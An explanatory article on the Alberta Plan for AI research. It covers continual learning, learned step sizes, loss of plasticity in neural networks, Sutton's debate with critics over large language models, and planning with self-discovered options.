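# The Alberta Plan for AI Research

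## What is the Alberta Plan, and what does it assume about how AI will advance?

The Alberta Plan is a research programme for artificial intelligence (AI) that Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published in August 2022 and revised that October. All three worked at the University of Alberta, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and the Edmonton office of the AI company DeepMind. Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The plan lists twelve steps toward a program that learns for as long as it runs, forms its own concepts and plans with them.

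In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski set out a five-to-ten-year plan, ending between 2027 and 2032, that aimed at a basic understanding of intelligence as computation. They set aside immediate applications of known techniques, though they expected greater intelligence to be good for the world. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), Sutton gave about a one-in-four chance that someone would create an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030. He called the plan a retreat because it goes back to the simplest setting in which each problem arises and tries to solve the problem there.

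The first six steps rework the basic methods for learning to describe, predict and control. Later steps add planning and assemble prototypes, up to an architecture called Oak. In the twelfth step, one agent enhances the intelligence of another. The authors did not expect anyone to follow the steps strictly in order. A complete system needs good components, but nobody can be sure which ones until someone has built the system. They therefore proposed to work on the components and the whole system at the same time, and accepted that some of the effort would be wasted.

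### The agent and its experience

The plan takes its basic picture from reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation and a reward from its environment and sends back an action. The reward is a single number, and the agent tries to maximize its total over time. The designer decides what earns a reward. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that it might come from winning a game of chess or, for a squirrel, from getting nuts. The stream of observations, actions and rewards is the agent's experience and its only source of information. The observations do not reveal the full state of the environment.

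The Alberta Plan's standard design, called the base agent, has four parts. Perception uses each new observation to update the state, the agent's running summary of its situation. Reactive policies are rules that choose an action for each state. One of them, the primary policy, controls what the agent does and is optimized for reward, while others may be optimized for other quantities. Each policy has a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward (or other quantity) to expect from a state. The transition model, also learned, predicts the state and reward that will follow an action.

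Value functions are what let an agent learn from a reward that arrives late. A chess program that earns its reward only by winning would learn very slowly if it had to wait for the end of each game. Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's main inventions, uses changes in the estimate instead. In its simplest form the learning signal is

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward just received and $V$ is the estimated value of a state. Suppose a win is worth 1, and capturing a piece lifts the program's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. No reward has arrived yet, but the signal is +0.2, and it immediately strengthens the tendency to make that move.

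The agent uses the transition model to plan. It imagines an action, predicts the result with the model, evaluates that result with its value functions, and adjusts its policies and values accordingly. The model may also predict the outcome of an option, which is a policy with a rule for when to stop following it. Sutton gave Patel the example of his own knowledge of how to travel from California to Edmonton, which covers the whole journey but not the muscle movements.

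Perception, policies and value functions must operate at every time step, in what Sutton and colleagues call the foreground. Learning for all four parts also happens in the foreground, while planning runs in the background whenever there is time for it. An agent that must react quickly needs short time steps, which leave too little time to find the best action. The agent therefore acts on its current policy while planning improves that policy for later. Sutton and colleagues considered perception the least understood part, and they did not know how to make planning work well in general when the agent's knowledge is approximate.

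### Four commitments

The plan's most distinctive commitment is to rely on ordinary experience rather than special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the environment. The Alberta Plan acknowledges that human input can improve an AI system in many ways, but gives it low priority because methods that rely on it typically don't improve in proportion to the available computing power.

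The Alberta Plan follows a rule it calls temporal uniformity, under which the agent's algorithms treat every time step alike. There is no training period after which learning stops, and an agent that learns, plans or builds new concepts does so at every step. The rule reduces the number of designs researchers have to consider. It also pushes research toward environments that keep changing, and so toward continual learning, in which the agent learns for as long as it operates. The Alberta Plan treats the rule as a discipline but allows that there may be good reasons to break it.

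The Alberta Plan is committed to methods that scale with computing power because that power has long grown exponentially. Learning and search can use ever more computation, unlike a researcher's insight into a particular domain. But computing power is always finite, and the plan argues that using it efficiently matters more as computers improve, because computation then accounts for more of an agent's performance.

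The remaining commitment is to study environments that contain other intelligent agents, including people. Such an environment may change its behaviour in response to the agent's actions, and the agent may have to communicate, cooperate or compete. The Alberta Plan singles out this case largely because of intelligence amplification, the use of one agent to improve another's perception, prediction or decisions. The authors consider this an important part of what AI could achieve.

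In 2022 most AI research relied on prepared data sets and on systems that stopped learning before anyone used them. The Alberta Plan departed sharply from this practice and described its own vision as "both classical and contrarian".

### The bitter lesson and the big world

The older of two arguments for these commitments comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which draws on seventy years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that used far more computation eventually did better. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems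 built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only the methods an agent needs to discover things for itself.

The bitter lesson generalizes from a few fields. Sutton told Patel that it is an empirical observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next seventy years. It also leaves a gap in the case for the plan, because a program could learn everything by general methods in a laboratory and then stop learning for good without contradicting the lesson. The Go program AlphaGo did more or less that, since its designers stopped its learning before its famous matches.

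The big world hypothesis holds that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Amii's 2022 account of the plan mentioned a "Big World Problem", and Sutton and his student Khurram Javed set out the hypothesis in writing in 2024. In such problems, an agent cannot store a correct policy for every situation, so it must rely on approximations. The best approximation for the part of the world it is in now will be a poor one for the part it enters next, so it has to keep learning. In this view, bigger computers do not help, because the world contains other agents that run on bigger computers too, and two equally large systems cannot fully model each other.

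*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who argue that the range of possible solutions shrinks as models take on more tasks. If they are right, a model trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds might converge on the process that generates the real one, and could then act in the real world without further learning. *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 conference paper, strengthens the case for the big world hypothesis. Earlier formal versions had to impose a limit on the agent's capacity by hand. This paper treats the agent as a computation running inside its environment, so being embedded there constrains it however large it grows.

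The hypothesis need not hold everywhere to be useful in practice. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who work at Amii, concede in *Position* that a checkers program gains nothing by learning further, because researchers have completely solved the game. They defend continual learning where the environment exceeds the agent's capacity and a reward signal remains available after deployment. Their clearest case is the ride-hailing company Lyft. Matching a driver to a passenger moves a car, which changes the next matching problem. In 2021 Lyft began updating its matching policy from results as they came in, and it credited the change with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue.

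### Large language models as the test case

A large language model (LLM) is a network trained first to predict human text and then usually refined by further training. LLMs have advanced by the route the plan rejects, and they are the obvious evidence against it. Sutton has nevertheless hardened his position. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast with Sutton and Javed, who had by then founded the company Oak Lab, he gave his main objection to LLMs: "Their weights never change." The weights are the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, and in an ordinary LLM they stay fixed while people use it.

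His other objection is that an LLM depends on what people have written, and that supply is finite. Developers can extend it with synthetic data generated by programs, but Sutton considers this "a big mistake" because any program that a person writes will describe a small world. Javed added that someone still has to judge which synthetic data is any good. When the interviewer pointed out that self-driving companies train successfully in simulation, he answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against the real world, and asked why the agent should not do this itself. Sutton has called neural networks' skilful use of language an amazing scientific breakthrough, but he estimates, without any measurement, that it is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

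In the 2025 interview he went further and denied that LLMs have goals or any standard for telling a right answer from a wrong one. He told Patel that they predict what a person would say but cannot predict how the world will respond. He also rejected the idea that an LLM could be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. He said that nothing in principle rules out starting from human knowledge, but that in practice researchers get locked into it and lose to those who don't.

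Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, was better but used much more computation. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Patel suggests that human text may be like fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to reach the next source of energy. His best evidence is that developers obtained gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad by applying reinforcement learning to LLMs. Nobody knew how to achieve this by reinforcement learning from scratch.

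Patel has the stronger argument on this point. A model that has learned from whether its solutions were correct has had a standard of right and wrong, regardless of whether the text it learned from first provided one. Sutton himself acknowledged that such models can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics. Javed has since shifted the dispute, telling Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much training beforehand as they like and that the big disagreement is about letting the model learn afterwards. Patel agrees that present LLMs lack continual learning, need enormous amounts of data and depend on a supply of human data that will run out. He expects LLMs to reach human-level generality first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

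People still disagree about whether a system with fixed weights can learn well enough by other means. An LLM can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at once. It can try one approach to a problem, detect that it has failed and start again. Patel thinks something close to continual learning might follow if information could pass from one window to the next. Many products already save notes or past conversations and supply them to the model later. Javed replies that context changes the model's state but not the model itself, and that an agent needs to change both. He cites people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

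Some products change their weights from use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that deploying a model, collecting data from its use and updating it takes one and a half to two hours, and that the method led Cursor Tab to show 21% fewer suggestions while users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Javed concedes that this is continual learning, so Sutton's four-word claim is too sweeping. But Cursor pools data from many users before each update. A person who wants to teach the model something particular has to compete with all the others, and updating from one person's examples as they arrive tends to destroy what the network has already learned.

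Two tests from late 2026 examined agents that keep their records while their weights stay fixed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five LLM agents sequences of three to five related machine learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or recovering an equation from noisy data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time. Both had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers scored the final solution. They also averaged the score of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes, which rewards finding good solutions early. The table shows the advantage of keeping records, in points on a 100-point scale.

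| Agent | Best-so-far score, averaged over time | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents reached good solutions sooner when they kept records, but only one finished with a clearly better solution. Agents that kept records led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from a quicker or better first attempt; after that, keeping records did not help any agent improve faster. In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents written lessons from either related or unrelated problems, and the related lessons did not reliably lead to better final solutions. The sequences were short, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

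*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on longer, more realistic work. Professionals in twelve fields wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels in which later work builds on earlier work, and an agent had to pass each level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. A second submission after diagnostic feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but this gain reflects the feedback and the extra attempt, so it does not isolate the effect of memory.

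These results fit Sutton's view that stored text is a weak substitute for learning, but they cannot establish it because neither test included an agent that updated its weights. Such an agent might have done no better.

### Discovery, and the case of mathematics

In *Richard Sutton*, a recorded talk on creativity and discovery from June 2026, Sutton said that generative AI can produce output that is novel or output that is good, but never both at once. He said the quality of good output comes from the examples the AI learned from, while the novelty of new output comes from chance. He argued that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, finding out which work and keeping those. A model that has learned only from examples can vary its output but has no way to evaluate it while running.

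Within months AI had settled several famous open problems. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation". In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which Scott Aaronson discussed in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude answers the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered it in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?". These results are both novel and good.

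The autumn's results do not contradict Sutton's claim, which covers only systems that rely on supervised learning, or learning from examples of desired output. In the same talk, he credited AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code with finding things both novel and good, and he said that developers had augmented some language models beyond supervised learning. As The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes, his target is "ordinary" generative AI that does not evaluate its own output as it runs. A proof can supply the missing evaluation, since each step either follows or does not. Whether the results bear on his claim depends on how the companies trained and ran their unreleased models, which the proofs do not reveal. The results do rule out the broader reading of his claim, that no system built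 around a language model could do original mathematics.

If the claim exempts any system that has a means of checking its work, it barely applies to the leading models, whose developers have been adding such means for years. It matters in practice only where nobody can readily check an answer.

Sutton has another reason to think mathematics is a poor test of the plan, which is that its rules are known, as they are in Go. He told Sequoia Capital that Lean, a program that checks proofs, already determines how each step changes the state of a proof, so an agent can plan without learning a transition model. In the physical world, or in a company full of particular people, an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. He added that no agent has learned such a model and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero is a counterexample, since it learned a model of the games it played and searched with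 it, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself.

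## How is the agent supposed to keep learning throughout its life?

The Alberta Plan begins with continual learning and leaves models of the world until Step 7, because a learned model goes out of date unless the agent can keep correcting it. Step 1 is the simplest setting, with no actions, rewards or neural network. A program receives lists of numbers and learns to predict another number, while the correct relation between them slowly changes. In Step 2, the program constructs its own inputs. Steps 3 to 6 extend the resulting methods to an agent that has to act.

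Neural networks fail at lifelong learning in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. In loss of plasticity, it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

### Step 1: a step size for every weight

At time $t$ the learner receives a vector of inputs, or features, $x_t$ and predicts

$$y_t = w_t \cdot x_t + b_t,$$

where $w_t$ holds one weight per feature and $b_t$ is an offset. It then receives the desired output $y^*_t$ and adjusts its weights and offset to reduce the squared error. The desired output comes from a formula of the same form, with hidden weights that drift over time, plus random noise. Because of the drift, the learner can never finish.

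The learner first normalizes each input by subtracting a running estimate of its mean and dividing by a running estimate of its standard deviation. Sutton and colleagues were surprised in 2022 that nobody had definitively established what this does when a program learns from one example at a time. Writing $\tilde{x}^i$ for the normalized input, the learner then changes each weight by

$$w^i_{t+1} = w^i_t + \alpha^i_t\,(y^*_t - y_t)\,\tilde{x}^i_t.$$

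The step size $\alpha^i$ sets how far weight $i$ moves in response to an error. An expert commonly picks one step size for the whole system. In Step 1 of the plan, the program instead learns a separate step size for each weight. Sutton and colleagues regard this as a modest kind of representation learning. The features stay the same, but the program learns which ones matter, giving relevant features large step sizes and irrelevant features small ones.

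Sutton published an algorithm for this in 1992, called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, explain how it works and test it against newer methods. After each prediction, IDBD makes the following calculations for every weight $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta &\leftarrow y^* - y \\
\beta_i &\leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i \\
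\alpha_i &\leftarrow e^{\beta_i} \\
w_i &\leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i \\
h_i &\leftarrow h_i\,[1 - \alpha_i x_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line computes the error. The product $\delta x_i$ gives the direction the latest example pushes the weight, and $h_i$ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the two have the same sign, the weight has been moving steadily one way and larger steps would have got it there sooner, so the second line raises $\beta_i$. If they have opposite signs, the weight has been overshooting or responding to noise, so $\beta_i$ falls. The constant $\theta$, the meta-step-size, sets how fast $\beta_i$ changes.

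The third line converts $\beta_i$ into a step size. The exponential keeps the step size positive and lets it change quickly by large factors. The fourth line is the ordinary weight update. The last line adds the newest change to the record and fades the older ones. The bracket marked with a plus sign replaces any negative number with zero. The algorithm requires computation within a constant factor of ordinary gradient descent.

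Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a problem with 20 inputs. Fifteen of the target weights are always zero and the other five are +1 or −1, with one of the five flipping sign every 20 examples. A good learner should keep the fifteen weights at zero and adjust the other five quickly. IDBD did as well as an "oracle" that was given the weights to ignore and the best fixed step size for the others. The widely used optimizers RMSProp and Adam did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one well-chosen step size. Both divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In this problem all inputs have the same variance and all weights share one error, so the gradients are about equally large and every weight gets the same step size.

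Another test has a single weight. The target is a hidden number plus noise of variance 1, and at each step the hidden number moves by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best step size is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{-\sigma^2 + \sqrt{\sigma^4 + 4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ this gives a step size of about 0.10, so the learner should move only a tenth of the way toward each new observation, since most of the error is noise. For $\sigma = 1$ it gives 0.62. Degris and colleagues drew a new $\sigma$ between 0 and 3 every 50,000 steps, and IDBD tracked the best step size throughout. RMSProp changed its step size in the wrong direction, because faster drift makes errors larger and RMSProp responds to larger errors with smaller steps.

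IDBD should do well on these problems, but Degris and colleagues also found a serious weakness. When they changed the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of $\theta$ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent did not change. The update for $\beta_i$ multiplies an error by a record of earlier errors, so targets 100 times larger make the update 10,000 times larger, which accounts for most of the shift. IDBD thus removes the need for an expert to choose step sizes, but someone must now choose $\theta$, which may be even harder. A 2012 extension called Autostep was designed to remove that choice as well. Degris and colleagues recommended combining IDBD with the kind of normalization that Adam uses, but they still considered practical step-size learning for deep networks an open question.

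*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) presents a framework that can combine a standard optimizer with Adam or a similar method for adjusting the step sizes. IDBD is a special case of this framework. It was competitive with the best hand-made step-size schedules, but the paper tests it only on problems that do not change over time.

More recently, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, applied IDBD's approach to a different quantity. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little toward zero at each update, so that old information fades. Their method, FADE, learns a separate decay rate for each weight. They tried it on the same 20-input problem, with these results in the version without noise:

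| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.63 |
| Gradient descent with fixed decay | 2.73 |
| FADE | 1.65 |
| IDBD | 1.49 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.30 |
| IDBD with FADE | 1.25 |

Learning the decay rates helps even when IDBD is already learning the step sizes, but it adds little to a well-chosen fixed rate. Ramesh and colleagues found much the same on a harder task, classifying a stream of handwritten characters whose labels change places every 2,500 images. FADE, applied only to the network's final layer, averaged 80.7% accuracy, while a well-chosen fixed decay rate on that layer reached 80.1%. FADE's main advantage is that it can recover from a bad starting rate. It does not solve IDBD's problem of scale, since Ramesh and colleagues still searched for a good meta-step-size in each experiment.

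### Step 2: generating, testing and replacing features

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that Step 2, which he described as continual deep learning, is "almost the most important" because it makes everything else possible. In this step, the learner builds new features by combining existing ones, rather than relying only on those it was given. It can keep only a limited number, so it must decide when to drop a feature, which one to drop and what to try instead. Sutton and colleagues expected the solution to be some form of generate and test, in which the learner proposes promising features, ranks them by usefulness and replaces the worst.

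In a neural network, each hidden unit computes a feature and gradient descent gradually improves it. Loss of plasticity first becomes a problem at this step, because linear networks do not suffer from it (*FIRE*, 2026).

The main evidence that ordinary deep networks lose plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The study turned the image collection ImageNet into a long sequence of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell a new pair of object types apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. After 2,000 tasks they did little better than a linear network, and at some step sizes they did worse.

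Another experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. Because the task gets harder as classes are added, they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to reduce accuracy, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

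In the failing networks, many units had died, meaning they output zero for every example, so no gradient reached them and they could not recover. The weights had also grown, which tends to slow learning, and many of the remaining units had become redundant. Adam made the problem worse, and so did dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. But networks trained with dropout looked no worse than others by these three measures, so something else must also contribute to the loss of learning ability.

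Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a new network learns well because its weights are small, random and varied, and that training uses up this variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains a network in the usual way but keeps adding fresh units. After each update, it gives every hidden unit a utility score,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it has recently sent only weak signals to the next layer. The algorithm then replaces a tiny fraction of the units in each layer, starting with the lowest score. A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network computes.

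A new unit starts with a utility of zero and would be the next one replaced, so the algorithm protects it for 100 updates in the ImageNet experiment and 1,000 on CIFAR-100. At the CIFAR-100 replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Gradient descent tests each new unit by either making it useful or leaving it with a low utility.

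Continual backpropagation outperformed the other methods on ImageNet and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting plasticity requires a source of randomness in addition to gradient descent. But in their own experiments, L2 regularization, which keeps weights small and adds no randomness, let networks keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It did not fully prevent the loss of plasticity when each task shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Randomness seems to help, but whether a network needs it may depend on the problem.

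Other researchers have since looked for better rules for what to reset and when. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit when its activity has effectively dropped to zero, and report that this beats competing methods and needs less tuning. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, propose resetting individual weights instead of whole units. Their method, as described in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), scores every weight and resets some of the least useful, either to new random values or to the average starting value.

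A theoretical result complicates the search for a cause. Researchers often judge a network's plasticity by the rank of its hidden layer, which is roughly the number of different features the layer provides. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can have nearly the highest possible rank and still be unable to learn a task at all. In one of their examples, the hidden layer distinguishes all the inputs except two, to which it does not respond. The new task depends entirely on those two, so gradient descent cannot learn it, while a wide enough random network would very probably learn most of it in a single step. The example is deliberately artificial, but it shows that plasticity depends on the task, so no measure that ignores the task can guarantee it. Wang and colleagues propose a measure based on the strength and consistency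 of the gradients for the new task, and it predicted more reliably which networks would learn.

### Why restoring plasticity does not prevent forgetting

The *Nature* study was not designed to measure forgetting. The ImageNet experiment never returned to an old task, and on CIFAR-100 Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. A network could therefore do well in both experiments while forgetting everything it was no longer trained on.

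Continual backpropagation can be expected to make forgetting worse, because its utility score reflects what a unit contributes to current predictions. A unit that matters only for an old task will score low until that task comes back, and by then the algorithm may have replaced it. *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation* (Jučas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with shuffled images of digits. Jučas trained networks on 2,500 tasks and brought the first one back every 100 tasks. Continual backpropagation forgot more than all four alternatives, including ordinary backpropagation and Adam, and its retention of the first task did not improve even after 25 repetitions.

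Jučas reduced the forgetting by replacing units less often or by resetting only some of a unit's weights, usually with a small loss of plasticity. Changing how the utility score is averaged over time also helped, which suggests that the algorithm had been resetting the wrong units. His thesis covers one small benchmark, so the effect may differ in size in larger networks, but the mechanism is plausible and the *Nature* results do not contradict it.

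Sutton proposes to solve forgetting by combining Steps 1 and 2. He told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" if every weight has its own learned step size and the network keeps generating and testing new units. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that need to change. Javed added that nobody could simply apply such algorithms to an existing language model, because a network has to be trained from scratch to learn its step sizes along with everything else. They hope to achieve this in the next couple of years. The proposal makes sense, but the evidence for step-size learning comes mostly from linear problems and final layers, and does not yet show that the combination prevents forgetting in a deep network.

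### Steps 3 to 6: prediction and control without end

In Steps 1 and 2 each example is independent of the one before. An agent's experience is a continuous stream in which the present depends on the past, and Step 3 repeats the earlier work in that setting. The agent now learns general value functions (GVFs), which estimate the future total of any signal the agent can observe, not only reward, given some way of behaving. For a signal $C$ and a policy $\pi$, one common form is

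$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the prediction looks. A robot might have one GVF for the current its motors will draw if it keeps driving, and another for the bumps it will feel if it turns left. Ideally it would learn both from the same stretch of experience. That requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one way of behaving while following another.

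The agent cannot observe everything that matters, so the features it finds in Step 3 must also include traces of earlier signals. The plan proposes building the agent's state this way. Sutton and colleagues suggest testing this approach with tasks modelled on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another.

Step 4 adds action through an actor-critic method, in which the actor is a policy and the critic is its value function. When things turn out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Sutton and colleagues start with a choice among a few actions with unknown payoffs. Then the situation begins to vary, later the agent's actions affect what happens next, and finally the agent must also find its own features. They expected Steps 1 to 3 to produce the critic, but had not worked out how the actor and critic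 should interact so that both could keep learning reliably.

Acting makes loss of plasticity harder to avoid, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes the data it learns from. Dohare and colleagues showed this with a simulated ant-like robot that earns reward for moving forward efficiently. The robot learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. With continual backpropagation and slight L2 regularization, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. L2 regularization alone also made the collapse less severe, but it made the weights so small that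 the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

This is strong evidence that standard methods can break down when an agent learns for a long time. The experiment still falls short of what the plan ultimately wants, since the ant returned to a standard starting position after at most 1,000 steps. Steps 5 and 6 do away with such restarts. If an agent never stops, its total reward may grow without limit, and totals can no longer show which policy is better. Researchers often avoid the difficulty by giving later rewards less weight. The plan has the agent maximize its average reward per time step, $\bar{r}$. The value of a state then becomes the extra reward, compared with the average, that the agent can expect from being there, and the learning signal is

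$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} - \bar{r} + v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t).$$

Suppose an agent averages $\bar{r} = 2$ units of reward per step. It now receives 5, but ends up in a state worth 1 unit less than the previous one. The signal is 5 − 2 − 1 = +2, so the action was better than expected even though it left the agent in a worse position. The agent has to learn $\bar{r}$ as it goes along.

Step 5 extends GVFs to this setting. An agent can predict how long a course of action will take, as well as the reward it will bring. Multiplying that time by $\bar{r}$ gives the reward the agent would normally have earned in the meantime, so it can tell whether a slow course with a high reward is worthwhile. Step 6 provides problems for testing these methods. Few such problems existed in 2022. They included a queueing problem and a simulated world where the agent forages for food. Most standard test problems were divided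 into separate episodes, and Sutton and colleagues wanted researchers to convert them into versions that never end.

According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton told an audience at MIT that Oak will require reliable continual learning, which the field has needed for 40 years. He saw solutions beginning to take shape in continual backpropagation and in methods that learn how to learn, but said "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he could not show any large-scale examples of Oak.

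## How is the agent supposed to form its own concepts and plan with them?

An agent built from the first six steps can learn from what happens to it, but it cannot plan. Steps 7 to 9 add planning with a learned model that looks one time step ahead. In Step 10, the agent forms its own concepts, which are goals it sets itself and longer courses of action for reaching them. In Step 11, called Oak, the agent keeps revising those concepts, and in Step 12 it uses its abilities to help another agent.

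### Steps 7 to 9: planning one step at a time

To plan, the agent picks a state, uses its model to predict what each action would lead to, and moves the state's value toward the best result. In the simplest case the agent stores a separate value for every state. With average reward as the objective, the update is then

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) - \bar{r} + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

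where $r(s,a)$ is the reward the model predicts, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the predicted probability of ending up in state $s'$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward per step. Suppose $\bar{r}$ is 2. One action should bring a reward of 3 and lead to a state worth 4, which comes to 3 − 2 + 4 = 5. Another should bring 1 and lead to a state worth 8, which comes to 7. The state's value becomes 7, and the agent has revised it without going there. Step 7 develops this method first for small problems and then for problems with too many states to list, where the agent has to estimate values from features.

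Step 8 assembles the first complete prototype. It extends Sutton's earlier Dyna architecture, in which an agent learns from both real and model-generated experience, by having the agent continually construct new features. The agent ranks its features to decide which ones its model should predict, then updates the ranking based on what it learns from modelling and planning. Sutton and colleagues expected this prototype to be "weak and limited in many ways" because its model predicts only one step at a time. At ten steps a second, imagining a half-hour drive would take 18,000 predictions, each starting from the result of the one before. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this area of reinforcement learning, explains that small errors compound over such a chain and can make the estimated values badly wrong.

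Step 9 concerns search control, the choice of which states to update and in what order. In a corridor of ten states, an agent that has just found a reward beyond the far end can update every state's value correctly in ten updates if it works backwards from the reward. If it starts each pass from the near end, it needs 91 updates, because each pass moves the new information back by only one state. Prioritized sweeping, a method from 1993, addresses this by first updating the states whose values are likely to change most. Order matters even more when the agent estimates values from shared features. Different orders can also turn the same basic update into very different kinds of planning, including the tree search used in Go programs.

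### Step 10: the STOMP progression

A model that predicts where a whole option will end can cover the same distance in far fewer predictions than a model that predicts one step at a time. Deciding which options to learn is difficult because there are so many possible ones. In the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning), the agent derives these options from its own features. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) develop each stage and test the whole sequence in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

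The agent starts from a highly ranked feature and sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where that feature is high. The subtask is "reward-respecting" if the agent still counts the ordinary reward it earns on the way. Stopping in state $s$ is then worth

$$z^i(s) = w \cdot x(s) + (\bar{w}^i - w_i)\,x_i(s).$$

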